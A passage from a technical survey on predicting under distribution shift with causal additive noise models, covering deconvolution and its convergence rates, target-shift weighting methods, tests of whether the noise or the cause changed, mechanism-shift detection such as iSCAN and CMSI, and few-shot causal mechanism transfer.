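(1/λ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. A nearly singular matrix has a small λ and therefore a large error bound, much like the test with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5.

### Removing the noise

An additive noise model has the form E = S + N, where S = φ(C). We first recover the distribution of S by deconvolution and then the distribution of C.

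The usual tool is the characteristic function. For a variable V, let κ_V(t) be the mean of exp(itV), which is the mean of cos(tV) plus i times the mean of sin(tV). Its values at all frequencies t determine the distribution of V. Because S and N are independent, the mean of exp(itS)exp(itN) is the product of the two means. The mechanism has not changed, so κ_N is the same as before, and

κ′_S(t) = κ′_E(t) / κ_N(t)

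If φ is invertible, the distribution of S determines that of C. For a smooth φ, the density of C at c is the density of S at φ(c) times the absolute slope of φ at c.

As an example, let φ(c) = 2c, let N be standard Gaussian, and suppose that the new effects are Gaussian with mean 6 and variance 5. Then

κ′_S(t) = exp(6it − 5t²/2) / exp(−t²/2) = exp(6it − 2t²)

This is the characteristic function of a Gaussian with mean 6 and variance 4, so the new causes have mean 3 and variance 1. If the old causes had mean 0 and variance 1, the best prediction of C from E changes from 0.4E to 0.6 + 0.4E.

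The division fails wherever κ_N(t) is zero. Lacour, in *Rates of convergence for nonparametric deconvolution*, assumes that κ_N is never zero, which is true of Gaussian and Laplace noise. Uniform noise on [−1, 1] has κ_N(t) = sin(t)/t, which is zero at every nonzero multiple of π. If the zeros are isolated, we can still recover the distribution of S, because characteristic functions are continuous and we can fill in the missing points from their neighbours. Fan (1988), in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem*, notes that the distribution is identifiable under uniform noise, although the standard estimator cannot handle it. But if κ_N is zero on an interval, two different distributions of S can give the same distribution of effects.

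For a post-nonlinear model, E = ψ(S + N), we first undo ψ and then proceed in the same way. (Schölkopf and colleagues justify the last step, from S to C, by the invertibility of ψ, but they must mean φ.)

### The square function

Suppose φ(c) = c², the old causes were uniform on [−2, 2], and the new ones are uniform on [0, 2]. Then C² has the same distribution in both populations, and so does E, so no one can detect the change from effects alone. Yet if the noise is small and E is near 1, the cause used to be near 1 or −1 with equal probability, and now it is always near 1. The old prediction, an expected cause of 0, is wrong by about 1.

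Deconvolution still works here, but it recovers only the distribution of C², and hence of |C|. We cannot tell how the probability of each value of |C| is split between positive and negative values of C. This ambiguity rules out a backward additive noise model, which lets us identify the causal direction, but it also makes P′(C) unrecoverable. If we know that C is never negative, for instance because it is a length, φ is invertible on the possible values and we can recover P′(C).

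### Why small errors grow

We estimate κ′_E(t) by averaging exp(ite) over the n new effects. The typical error is at most 1/√n and is close to that at high frequencies. Dividing by κ_N(t) magnifies this error. For standard Gaussian noise, κ_N(t) = exp(−t²/2), which is only 0.011 at t = 3, so the error there grows by a factor of about 90. With 10,000 effects, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.9, which is almost as large as the maximum absolute value of any characteristic function, 1.

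The table compares Gaussian and Laplace noise, both with variance 1. For Laplace noise, κ_N(t) = 1/(1 + t²/2). The sample sizes are roughly those needed to reduce the error in κ′_S(t) to 0.1.

| Frequency t | Gaussian: error multiplied by | Gaussian: effects needed | Laplace: error multiplied by | Laplace: effects needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 270 | 1.5 | 230 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 5500 | 3 | 900 |
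| 3 | 90 | 810,000 | 5.5 | 3000 |
| 4 | 3000 | 890 million | 9 | 8100 |

Frequency 3 corresponds to a pattern that repeats about every 2.1 units. If the density of S has ripples of that length, Gaussian noise shrinks them to a ninetieth of their height in the density of E, so sampling error easily hides them.

Estimators therefore ignore frequencies above some cutoff. For standard Gaussian noise, Fan's cutoff is √(log n / 2), where n is the number of observed effects. It is 2.1 for 10,000 effects and 2.6 for a million, so a hundred times as much data adds little detail.

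In practice, we also have to estimate the noise distribution, usually from residuals. *Deconvolution with Unknown Error Distribution* (2009) studies this problem. With 1000 residuals, the estimate of κ_N(t) has an error of about 0.03, which is larger than the true value of 0.011 at t = 3. Dividing by this estimate gives a meaningless result, so the number of old labelled pairs also limits which frequencies we can use.

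### How fast the estimates improve

Fan derives the best possible rates for estimating the density of S at a point. These rates depend on how fast κ_N(t) shrinks as t grows, which is faster for smoother noise distributions. The table below gives the rates for a density with a bounded second derivative. Its last column starts from 10,000 effects and treats the rates as exact.

| Noise | Mean squared error | Extra data needed to halve the typical error |
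|---|---|---|
| none | n^(−4/5) | 6 times as much |
| Laplace | n^(−4/9) | 23 times as much |
| Gaussian | (log n)^(−2) | 10,000 times as much |

The cumulative distribution function is a little easier to estimate because it averages over fine detail, but with Gaussian noise the error still falls only like a power of log n. Another measure of error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to be moved to turn the estimate into the true distribution. For Laplace noise, *Minimax rates of convergence for Wasserstein deconvolution with supersmooth errors* (2013) gives an upper bound of order n^(−1/7) for the kernel estimator. At that rate, halving the error takes 128 times as much data.

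These rates are for the hardest density in a broad class. The error can fall faster if the density of S is very smooth, because it then has little high-frequency content to lose. Lacour derives the rates for such densities. When S and N are both Gaussian, with variances τ² and σ², the integrated squared error falls like n^(−τ²/(τ² + σ²)), up to a logarithmic factor. This is n^(−1/2) when the variances are equal and n^(−4/5) when S has four times the variance of the noise. The estimator achieves these rates without assuming that S is Gaussian.

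Some quantities don't require deconvolution at all. The mean and variance of S are those of E minus those of N, and their errors shrink at the usual rate of 1/√n, provided that the fourth moments are finite. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², a result known as Tweedie's formula also gives the mean of S among cases with E = e:

e + σ² · (slope of log p′(e))

This formula contains only the density of the effects and its slope. In the example with φ(c) = 2c, the slope at e = 5 is 0.2, so S has mean 5.2 and C has mean 2.6, which matches 0.6 + 0.4 · 5. The slow rates for the density of S are therefore too pessimistic if φ is linear and we only want the expected cause. For a curved φ, the formula gives the expected value of φ(C) but not of C.

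### Estimating weights instead of a density

In machine learning, this problem is called continuous target shift if the cause is continuous and is the target of the prediction. The usual approach is to estimate the density ratio

ω(c) = p′(c)/p(c)

and to use it, as under covariate shift, to weight the old labelled pairs when fitting a regression of C on E.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RETASA*, find ω from the equation

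p′(e)/p(e) = ∫ ω(c) p(c|e) dc

which follows from the first equation of this section on dividing by p(e). For a positive test in the hospital example, the left-hand side is 0.45/0.24 = 1.875. The right-hand side averages the weights 0.625 and 2.5 with the old probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, which also gives 1.875.

The equation does not require additive noise, but it must have only one solution. Kim and colleagues therefore assume completeness, which means that a function h must be zero if h(C) has mean zero given every value of E. This is injectivity restricted to changes with a square-integrable density ratio. The square function violates completeness when the old cause distribution is symmetric around zero, because h(c) = c then has mean zero given every value of E.

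Even with a unique solution, a small error in p′(e)/p(e) can cause a large error in ω, just as in deconvolution. The ReTaSA method therefore adds a penalty, α times the mean squared difference between ω(C) and 1. This pulls the weights towards 1, which means no change, unless the new effects give clear evidence of a change. Replacing the conditional means with kernel averages reduces the problem to a system of linear equations, one for each old pair.

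Kim and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if α and the kernel bandwidth shrink slowly enough. The proof requires bounded variables, smooth densities that stay above some positive number, new effects within the range of the old ones, and a sufficiently regular ω. The lower limit on the joint density is restrictive because every combination of cause and effect in the range must be possible.

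Their simulation uses an invertible additive noise model:

E = C + 3 tanh(C) + N

N is standard Gaussian, the old causes are Gaussian with mean 0, and the new causes follow a narrower Gaussian with mean 0.5. Each experiment used fitted polynomials of degree 5 and was repeated 50 times. Compared with leaving all weights at 1, ReTaSA reduced the squared error of the weights by more than 75%. The reduction was about 60% for an earlier method, L2IWE, and about 25% for kernel mean matching, from *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). As the old sample grew from 100 to 1000 pairs, ReTaSA's reduction in prediction error rose from about 15% to 22%, while the number of new effects made little difference.

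They also tried two real data sets. The first has 1035 baseball players, with height as the cause of weight. They predicted the heights of outfielders from their weights after training on players in other positions. The second has weather records from Szeged, Hungary, with temperature as the cause of humidity. For each year from 2006 to 2016, they trained on January to October and predicted the temperature in November and December. The table gives the percentage reduction in mean squared prediction error, with standard deviations across trials. The "oracle" weights use the real new causes, which would normally be unknown.

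| Weights | Baseball | Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 12.7 ± 1.0 | 35.6 ± 26.2 |
| ReTaSA | 6.7 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 15.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 3.1 ± 5.2 | 0.5 ± 65.1 |
| L2IWE | −5.9 ± 1.8 | −8.4 ± 27.6 |

ReTaSA achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on both, while L2IWE made the predictions worse on average. However, the cause distribution was probably not the only thing that changed. Teams may choose heavier players of a given height for some positions, and the season can affect humidity in ways that do not involve temperature. The results are therefore better evidence that the weights help in practice than that only the cause distribution changed.

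### Rates for the density ratio

Kim and colleagues' error bound depends on α and the bandwidth, but they did not work out which values are best for a given sample size. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, prove an explicit rate for a related estimator. They choose ω so that every feature a kernel can represent has the same average over the weighted old effects as over the new effects, again with a penalty on ω to keep the solution stable.

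Let U be the operator that turns a weight function into these weighted averages, and let T be U followed by its adjoint. Liu and Guo assume that ω = T^ι v for some function v in the kernel's function space, where a larger ι means a more regular ω. With n old pairs and n new effects, the error of the estimate, measured in the norm of that space, then falls like

n^(−ι/(2ι+2))

No method can achieve a better rate under this assumption alone. For ι = 1 the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The usual quadratic penalty cannot benefit from larger values of ι, but stopping a gradient method early or discarding the small eigenvalues of T can. With either of these, the rate approaches n^(−1/2) as ι grows.

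This is much faster than the logarithmic rate for Gaussian noise because of the assumption about ω. T almost eliminates any detail of the cause distribution that barely affects the effects, so a function of the form T^ι v contains hardly any such detail. Liu and Guo acknowledge that the assumption is more restrictive than the usual ones for kernel regression.

The assumption also removes the ambiguity of the square function, but only by excluding the difficult cases. If the old causes are symmetric around zero and the kernel treats c and −c alike, every ω that satisfies the assumption is symmetric too. The method would then estimate that positive and negative causes of the same size are still equally common, even if all the new causes are positive.

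Liu and Guo present no experiments, and their guarantee applies only to very large samples. For ι = 1, kernels with values up to 1 and 95% confidence, n must be at least about 940 million. Such constants are usually pessimistic, so the estimator may work with far less data, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Liu and Guo also show that regression with the estimated weights reaches the best rate for ordinary kernel regression if n^(2ι/(2ι+2)) is at least the number of labelled pairs used for the regression. For ι = 1, a regression on 1000 pairs would need a million other labelled pairs, and as many new effects, to estimate the weights. Liu and Guo call this condition "somewhat stringent", since labelled pairs are costly.

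## Recovering changed noise, and deciding which part changed

Suppose an instrument gives readings E = φ(C) + N and wears out, so that its noise changes while φ and the distribution of the measured quantity C stay the same. We have old pairs of C and E and a sample of new readings. As before, let S = φ(C). Applying the fitted φ to the old causes gives the distribution of S, which is still valid. Schölkopf and colleagues then recover the new noise by deconvolution, this time removing S from the effects:

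κ′_N(t) = κ′_E(t) / κ_S(t)

Let q′ be the density of the new noise. The new causal conditional is

p′(e|c) = q′(e − φ(c))

and Bayes' rule gives the new anticausal conditional:

p′(c|e) = q′(e − φ(c)) p(c) / p′(e)

This calculation works even if φ isn't invertible. With φ(c) = c², for example, we already know how the causes split between positive and negative values because p(c) has not changed. The division still amplifies sampling error, but now the smoothness of S determines how fast the error grows.

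In the earlier example with φ(c) = 2c and standard Gaussian C and N, the old effects have variance 5 and the best prediction of C is 0.4e. If the new effects have mean 0 and variance 8, the new noise has variance 8 − 4 = 4. Given C = c, the effect is now Gaussian with mean 2c and variance 4, and the best prediction of C becomes 0.25e.

### Two explanations for the same effects

The same new effects could also come from a wider distribution of causes with the old noise:

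| Explanation | Variance of C | Variance of N | Prediction of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 1 | 1 | 0.4e |
| The noise changed | 1 | 4 | 0.25e |
| The cause changed | 1.75 | 1 | 0.44e |

If the noise grew, each effect is weaker evidence about its cause, and the prediction should move towards zero. If the causes spread out, the prediction should move away from zero. Both explanations give the same Gaussian distribution of effects, so a larger sample of effects wouldn't help us choose between them.

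*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) gives a similar Gaussian example. Adding noise to a covariate X makes X less informative about the outcome, while adding the same amount of noise to a variable upstream of X makes X more informative. The covariates have the same distribution in both cases, so no rule based only on unlabelled covariates can be right in both.

Sometimes the effects show which part changed. If their variance had fallen from 5 to 3, unchanged causes would require noise with a variance of −1, so the cause must have changed.

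### Trying both deconvolutions

*Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* turns this idea into a test. It assumes that φ is the same in both populations and that either the noise or the distribution of S has changed, but not both. We carry out two deconvolutions on the new effects:

1. Remove the old distribution of S. If a valid probability distribution remains, the noise may have changed.
2. Remove the old noise. If a valid distribution remains, the cause may have changed.

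The working paper prints the first operation twice, but its examples show that the second should use the noise. If only one of the two operations gives a valid result, we know which part changed.

The paper's example has a uniform S and Gaussian noise with mean 0. Suppose S is uniform on [−3, 3] and the noise variance rises from 1 to 2. Removing S from the new effects leaves a Gaussian with variance 2, while removing the old noise leaves S plus a Gaussian with variance 1. Both results are valid distributions, so the test can't determine whether the noise grew or the distribution of S became blurred.

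The same problem arises whenever the new effects are distributed like the old effects plus an independent term W. We can add W to the noise or to S, and both explanations fit. This often happens when an instrument simply becomes noisier.

Now let the noise variance fall from 2 to 1. Removing S leaves a Gaussian with variance 1, which is the new noise. Removing the old noise would require a variable V such that V plus a Gaussian with variance 2 has the same distribution as S plus a Gaussian with variance 1. If we cancel a Gaussian with variance 1 on both sides, V plus a Gaussian with variance 1 must be uniform on [−3, 3]. But adding Gaussian noise to any variable produces a density that is positive everywhere, so no such V exists, and the noise must have changed.

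It may take a lot of data to notice this. Comparing variances doesn't help, because the new effects have variance 4, which is more than the old noise variance of 2. The ratio κ′_E(t)/κ_N(t) reaches 2.8 at t = 2.5, although no characteristic function can exceed 1. But κ′_E(2.5) is only 0.0055, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.007 with 10,000 effects. If S were uniform on [−1, 1] instead, the test would be easy, because the new effects would have variance 4/3, less than the old noise variance.

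### Removing the widest Gaussian

When both deconvolutions work, we need another assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues suppose that the noise is Gaussian with mean zero both before and after the change, and that S is indecomposable in both populations. They take the distribution of the effects and remove the widest Gaussian that leaves a valid density. That Gaussian is the distribution of the noise, and the remainder is the distribution of S.

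In the ambiguous example, the widest Gaussian we can remove from the new effects has variance 2, and removing it leaves the old uniform distribution, so we conclude that the noise changed. The other explanation would make the new S a uniform variable plus a Gaussian one, which the assumption rules out.

The uniform example doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption, because a variable that is uniform on [−3, 3] is decomposable. It is the sum of a variable that is uniform on [−1.5, 1.5] and an independent coin flip worth −1.5 or 1.5. But the method needs only the weaker condition that S has no Gaussian component, meaning that S is not distributed like V + G with G Gaussian, non-constant and independent of V.

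If S has no Gaussian component, the widest Gaussian we can remove is exactly the noise. To see why, let the true noise have variance σ², and suppose we could remove a Gaussian with a larger variance σ² + δ, leaving some variable V. Then V plus a Gaussian with variance σ² + δ would have the same distribution as S plus a Gaussian with variance σ². If we cancel a Gaussian with variance σ² from both sums, V plus a Gaussian with variance δ has the same distribution as S, so S would have a Gaussian component, which contradicts the assumption.

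Every indecomposable variable meets the weaker condition, and so does every bounded variable, even if it is decomposable. A Laplace variable also meets it, because its density has a corner that adding a Gaussian would smooth away.

The condition must also hold for the new S, which we never observe. The old pairs can make it plausible for the old causes, but a new group of causes may well contain an extra, roughly Gaussian source of variation, which the method would attribute to the noise. The method depends just as much on the assumption that the noise has mean zero. If every effect rises by one unit, a shift in S and a shift in the noise explain the data equally well, and only this assumption rules out the shift in the noise.

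### Zeros of the Fourier transform

The second test of Schölkopf and colleagues uses the zeros of the effects' characteristic function, κ_E. Since κ_E(t) = κ_S(t)κ_N(t), each zero comes from S or from the noise, and we can tell which from the old pairs. We then check which zeros remain in the characteristic function of the new effects.

For S uniform on [−3, 3], κ_S(t) = sin(3t)/(3t), which is zero at π/3, 2π/3 and so on. Gaussian noise has no zeros, so all the zeros of κ_E come from κ_S. Suppose S becomes uniform on [−2, 2] while the noise keeps its variance of 1. At t = π/3, κ′_E is then about 0.24. With 100 effects the sampling error is about 0.07, so we could see that the zero has gone. If S had stayed the same, the zero would have remained whatever happened to the noise, so the cause must have changed.

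A zero that remains is weaker evidence. In the ambiguous example, adding a Gaussian component to S leaves all its zeros in place, so the test cannot distinguish that change from larger noise. The test is also useless if neither S nor the noise has any zeros, as when both are Gaussian or Laplace.

The 2012 paper presents both tests as "rough ideas" and gives no theorems or experiments for either test. According to the working paper, its authors were still looking for conditions under which only one explanation is possible.

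Both tests can mislead us if the cause and the noise change together. In the Gaussian example, S had variance 4 and the noise had variance 1. Suppose both variances become 3, so the effects have variance 6. One deconvolution gives noise with variance 2, and the other gives S with variance 5. Both results are valid distributions, but neither has the correct variance of 3.

### When new causes are available too

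With new pairs of C and E, we can compare the cause distributions directly and test separately whether the mechanism has changed. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) does this by pooling the old and new data and training two classifiers to predict which data set each case came from. One classifier uses only the input, and the other uses both the input and the output. If the conditional of the output given the input hasn't changed, the output adds no information about the data set once the input is known, so the two classifiers should do equally well. The difference between their prediction losses measures the change in the conditional.

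The obvious alternative of fitting a model to each data set and measuring its error on the other can wrongly suggest that the mechanism changed, because a model also predicts badly where it had no training data. In a two-dimensional benchmark with an unchanged mechanism, an exchange score of this kind rose from 0.001 to 0.346 as the two ranges of inputs moved apart.

### iSCAN

With many variables, the task is to find those whose mechanisms differ between data sets. *iSCAN* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2023) looks for them without first estimating a causal graph for each data set. Comparing estimated graphs can miss changes, because two graphs can be identical even though a function or a noise distribution has changed.

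They call each data set an environment. Every environment comes from the same underlying additive noise model, in which some mechanisms may have changed and some arrows may have disappeared. A variable is shifted if its distribution given its direct causes differs between at least two environments. The method assumes:

- There are no hidden common causes.
- Each function is nonlinear in every direct cause.
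- The noise has mean zero, and the second derivative of its log density is a nonzero constant. For a density on the whole real line, this means that the noise is Gaussian.

The method starts by finding a leaf, which is a variable with no effects. A variable is a leaf if the second derivative of the log joint density with respect to that variable has zero variance across the data. Let X be a leaf with function f and noise variance σ². In the log joint density, x appears only in the term −(x − f)²/(2σ²), where f is evaluated at the direct causes of X, so the second derivative is −1/σ² at every data point. If X has effects, x also appears inside their functions, which are nonlinear, so the second derivative varies from point to point.

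To find out whether a leaf has shifted, Chen and colleagues pool all the environments and compute the same derivative for the pooled density. With two environments, functions f₁ and f₂ and the same noise variance σ², it is

−1/σ² + π(1 − π)(f₁ − f₂)²/σ⁴

Here π is the probability that a case with these values came from the first environment. If f₁ = f₂, the second term is zero and the derivative is constant. The derivative stays constant even if the distribution of the direct causes has changed, because that change affects only π. A change further up the graph therefore doesn't make an unchanged mechanism look shifted.

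Suppose instead that f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 2 for some values of the direct causes that are equally common in both environments, and that σ = 1. At x = 1, a case is equally likely to come from either environment, so the derivative is −1 + 4/4 = 0. At x = 5, the case almost certainly comes from the second environment, and the derivative is close to −1. The derivative is no longer constant, so X has shifted. A change in the noise variance also makes the derivative vary, so the test can't distinguish a change in the function from a change in the noise.

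The algorithm finds a leaf that all the environments share, tests it, removes it and repeats with the remaining variables. No estimated variance is exactly zero in a finite sample, so Chen and colleagues divide the variance in the pooled data by the smallest variance in any single environment. In their main experiments, they flag the variable if this ratio exceeds 2. The estimation uses kernels, and its running time grows with the cube of the pooled sample size.

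The iSCAN paper tests the method in simulations with 10 to 50 variables, a fifth of which change mechanism between two environments, with 500 points from each environment. iSCAN had a higher F₁ score than all six competing methods, even with Laplace and Gumbel noise, which violate its noise assumption. With functions drawn at random from Gaussian processes, iSCAN sometimes wrongly flagged more variables on sparse graphs than DCI, a method for linear models. The paper attributes this to the automatic cutoff used in that experiment, since the variables with the highest ratios were usually the ones that had changed. The simulated shifts were all changes of function, so the experiments don't show how well iSCAN detects a change in the noise alone.

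### Arbitrary noise, and changes in the noise alone

*Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise* (Xia, Cui and colleagues, 2025) drops the Gaussian assumption. For a leaf, the first derivative of the log density with respect to x depends only on the residual x − f, whatever the noise distribution. The paper's method, CMSI, predicts this derivative from the residual. A variable is a leaf if the prediction is perfect within a single environment, and that leaf has shifted if the prediction is imperfect in the pooled data.

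Their theorem makes an exception for functions that are identical in all environments, which is exactly the case where only the noise has changed. If the direct causes also keep their distribution, the exception arises because the pooled data follow an ordinary additive noise model whose noise is a mixture of the old and new noise, and CMSI allows any noise distribution. iSCAN can detect such a change because it assumes Gaussian noise, and a mixture of two Gaussians with different variances isn't Gaussian.

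Xia and colleagues tested CMSI with six noise distributions and up to 50 variables. It had the highest F₁ score in most settings, and its results were stable with as few as 200 points per environment. Again, the simulated shifts changed the function.

Both teams also analysed gene activity in ovarian cancer patients. iSCAN singled out the genes BIRC3 and PRKAR2B, while CMSI singled out BIRC3 and FAS. Other studies link all three genes to cancer, but nobody knows which mechanisms differ between the groups of patients, so we can't tell from these results which method is more accurate.

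*Dissecting Causal Mechanism Shifts via FANS* (2026) separates changes in the function from changes in the noise. FANS fits a model in one environment, applies it to data from another and tests whether the inferred noise depends on the direct causes. With additive noise, a function φ in the first environment and φ′ in the second, the inferred noise is

E − φ(C) = N′ + (φ′(C) − φ(C))

If only the noise changed, the term in brackets is zero and the result is independent of C. If the function changed, the result depends on C, unless the two functions differ only by a constant. A constant shift in the function has the same effect on the data as a shift in the mean of the noise, so no data can distinguish them.

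FANS also covers models with non-additive noise, where simultaneous changes in the function and the noise can be impossible to separate without a further assumption. In an additive noise model with mean-zero noise, a simultaneous change is not a problem if there are enough new pairs, because one can fit φ′ to them separately and compare the two sets of residuals.

All these methods can mistake the influence of a hidden common cause for a change in the mechanism, as in the earlier example with U. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) studies mechanism shifts in the presence of hidden common causes and selection. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (2024) uses independent component analysis to look for shifts in unobserved variables, so its method allows at most one Gaussian noise term, whereas iSCAN requires all of them to be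 Gaussian.

### How much each change matters

A large change in a mechanism may have little effect on the quantity of interest. *Why did the distribution change* (2021) therefore attributes a change in a distribution to the individual mechanisms. Takada and Shingaki (2026), in *What Moved the Alarm Score?*, treat each variable's function and noise separately. They study alarms in industrial systems, where engineers need a diagnosis before they have many measurements of the fault.

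Suppose E = bC + N, where all means are zero and the noise variance is 1, and the alarm score is the mean of E². If b and the variance of C both rise from 1 to 2, the score rises from 2 to 9. Changing only b would raise it to 5, and changing only the variance of C would raise it to 3, so the contribution of each change depends on which we make first. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, attributing (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 of the increase to the function and (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 to the cause.

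Treating a mechanism as one unit can hide changes that cancel. If b falls from 2 to 1 while the noise variance rises from 1 to 3.5, and C keeps a variance of 1, the score falls only from 5 to 4.5. The change in the function lowered the score by 3 and the change in the noise raised it by 2.5, which matters to an engineer who could repair one of them.

With many variables, there are too many orders to try one by one. Takada and Shingaki show how to compute the values exactly in polynomial time for linear models with a known causal order and quadratic scores. They estimate how the faulty system differs from the well-measured normal one, which requires fewer new measurements if only a few coefficients have changed.

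## Using one mechanism across several labelled data sets

If we have some pairs of C and E from the new distribution, we no longer need to infer the new noise distribution from effects alone. When P(C) and the noise distribution have both changed but φ has not, Schölkopf and colleagues fit a single function f to the old and new pairs together and require the residuals E − f(C) to be independent of C within each data set. They call this conditional ANM (additive noise model).

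They adapt the regression method that minimises HSIC, a kernel measure of dependence. One natural objective is the sum of the HSIC values in the two data sets, plus a penalty on large weights. Adding a constant to the residuals does not change HSIC, so the average residual may differ between the data sets.

### Why pooling the data fails

It would be simpler to merge the data sets and require independence in the whole. But the merged data can violate the model even if each data set satisfies it. Let φ(c) = c. In the first data set, C is 0 or 1 and N is −1 or 1. In the second, C is 1 or 2 and N is −2 or 4. Within each set, all four combinations are equally likely, and the sets are equally large. The residuals from the true function are:

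| C | First data set | Second data set | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 1 | – | −1, 1 |
| 1 | −1, 1 | −2, 4 | −2, −1, 1, 4 |
| 2 | – | −2, 4 | −2, 4 |

In the pooled data, both the mean and the spread of the residual increase with C. No other function would make the residual independent of C, because the pooled distribution of E has a different shape at each value of C. Ordinary regression also finds the wrong function. The mean of E is 0, 1.5 and 3 at the three values of C, which gives a slope of 1.5, although the slope is 1 in each data set.

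The data-set label acts like a hidden common cause, since it influences both the cause and the noise. If only one of the two distributions had changed, pooling would not have created any dependence. The residuals would have had the same distribution at every value of C, either because the noise distribution was the same in both sets, or because the cause distribution was the same and so every value of C came with the same mixture of old and new noise.

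Once we have φ, the new residuals give us the new noise density q′, and the new causal conditional is q′(e − φ(c)). Twenty new pairs give us twenty noise values to use at every value of C, whereas a method that doesn't assume additive noise would need new pairs near each value of C we care about. To predict the cause, we apply Bayes' rule with P′(C), estimated from the new causes. Schölkopf and colleagues tried conditional ANM only on a toy example, so we don't know how well it works on real data.

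### When the function changes

In the opposite case, φ changes to φ′ while P(C) and the noise density q stay the same. For example, someone might turn up an amplifier whose noise arises after the amplification. We fit φ′ to the new pairs alone and reuse the old distributions:

p′(e|c) = q(e − φ′(c))

p′(c|e) = q(e − φ′(c)) p(c) / p′(e)

where p′(e) is the integral of q(e − φ′(c)) p(c) over all causes. With standard Gaussian C and N, a change from φ(c) = 2c to φ′(c) = 3c changes the best prediction of C from 0.4e to 0.3e.

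How many new pairs we save by reusing the old noise distribution depends on how hard φ′ is to fit. Suppose we know that φ′ is a straight line through the origin. With 100 new pairs, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.1. Estimating the 95th percentile of the noise with the same standard error would take about 450 new residuals, so reusing the old distribution reduces the requirement from about 450 pairs to 100. If φ′ is a complicated curve that takes thousands of pairs to fit, we save very little.

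Knowing q can also make φ′ easier to fit. With Laplace noise, for instance, maximum likelihood needs about half as many pairs as least squares to estimate the slope equally well.

The calculation is wrong if the noise has changed too. If its variance has risen from 1 to 4 in the example, the best prediction of C is 0.23e rather than 0.3e, and the range that should contain 90% of the effects of a given cause contains only 59% of them. We can check for this by comparing the new residuals with the old ones. A hundred pairs would easily reveal a change this large, but we could miss a smaller one with only ten pairs, which is when reusing the old noise is most tempting.

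*The Causal Round Trip* (2025) gives a theorem of this kind for graphs with many variables. If two populations share the causal graph and the distributions of all the independent noises, one has to relearn only the mechanisms that changed.

### Causal mechanism transfer

Teshima, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation by Causal Mechanism Transfer*, drop the requirement that the noise be additive. They assume that an invertible map Φ turns independent noises into all the observed variables, including the one to be predicted. Φ must be the same in every population, but the noise distributions may change in any way. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning*, call this an independent-component shift. The additive noise model is the special case

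(C, E) = Φ(N₁, N₂) = (N₁, φ(N₁) + N₂)

This map is invertible even if φ is not.

The method needs several large source data sets and a few labelled cases from the target population. It has three steps:

1. Learn Φ from the source data sets.
2. Use the inverse of Φ to extract the noises of each target case, and form every combination of the extracted values.
3. Put the combinations through Φ to generate artificial target cases, and fit a predictor to them.

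The first step uses nonlinear independent component analysis, which generally can't recover the noises from a single data set. Several data sets help because Φ stretches space in the same way in all of them. This factor cancels when we compare the densities p₁ and p₂ of two sources at the same data point z:

log p₁(z) − log p₂(z) = Σ (log q₁ⱼ(nⱼ) − log q₂ⱼ(nⱼ))

Here nⱼ is the jth of the noise values that generate z, and q₁ⱼ and q₂ⱼ are its densities in the two sources. Each term in the sum depends on only one noise, so Teshima and colleagues train a classifier to recognise whether a case carries the correct source label and restrict its output to a sum of this form. An invertible neural network computes the values nⱼ. When the noise distributions differ enough between sources, the classifier can be accurate only if the network separates the noises.

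An additive noise model with φ(c) = c² and two target cases, (1, 1.5) and (2, 3.8), illustrates the other two steps. The noise values are 0.5 and −0.2, and swapping them gives two artificial cases, (1, 0.8) and (2, 4.5). With six cases and four variables, there are 6⁴ = 1296 combinations of noise values.

Suppose Φ is known exactly. Then the average loss of any fixed predictor over all the combinations is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss in the target population. Teshima and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance, whatever the noise distributions.

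With additive noise, we can see where the improvement comes from. If a predictor g differs from φ by h(C) = φ(C) − g(C), its squared error is

h(C)² + 2h(C)N + N²

Recombination doesn't change the averages of the first and last terms. The middle term matters in small samples because the noise may happen to correlate with the cause. After recombination, every cause value is paired with every noise value, so this correlation is exactly zero. However, a flexible predictor of E would then reproduce φ plus the average target residual, which we can calculate directly. Recombination is more useful for predicting a cause, or when the noise isn't additive.

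In practice, Φ has to be estimated. For D variables, n target cases and losses of at most B, Teshima and colleagues bound the resulting excess error by a sum that includes three main terms:

- a constant times the error in Φ and its first derivatives
- 4D times a measure of how flexible the predictors are
- 2DB√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is a chosen probability of failure

More target cases don't reduce the first term. The third term depends on n rather than the number of combinations, so 1296 artificial cases don't reduce it as much as 1296 real ones would. For D = 4, n = 6 and δ = 0.05, the third term is about 4.4B, which is more than the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative for samples as small as those in the experiment.

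### The gasoline experiment

Teshima and colleagues tested the method on 19 years of data from 18 countries. They predicted gasoline consumption per car from income per person, the gasoline price and the number of cars per person. They took each country in turn as the target, used six randomly chosen years of its data for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the mean squared error for seven of the countries, scaled so that 1 is the leave-one-out error of a predictor trained on the target country's full data.

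| Target country | Target data only | Mechanism transfer | Source data only | Source and target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16.99 | 6.71 | 229.65 | 210.59 |
| United States | 4.98 | 1.60 | 21.53 | 12.28 |
| United Kingdom | 5.95 | 2.66 | 15.92 | 10.05 |
| Denmark | 3.26 | 3.23 | 30.79 | 28.12 |
| Ireland | 3.05 | 4.35 | 135.57 | 12.34 |
| Japan | 10.55 | 12.32 | 8.10 | 8.38 |
| Netherlands | 3.75 | 3.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

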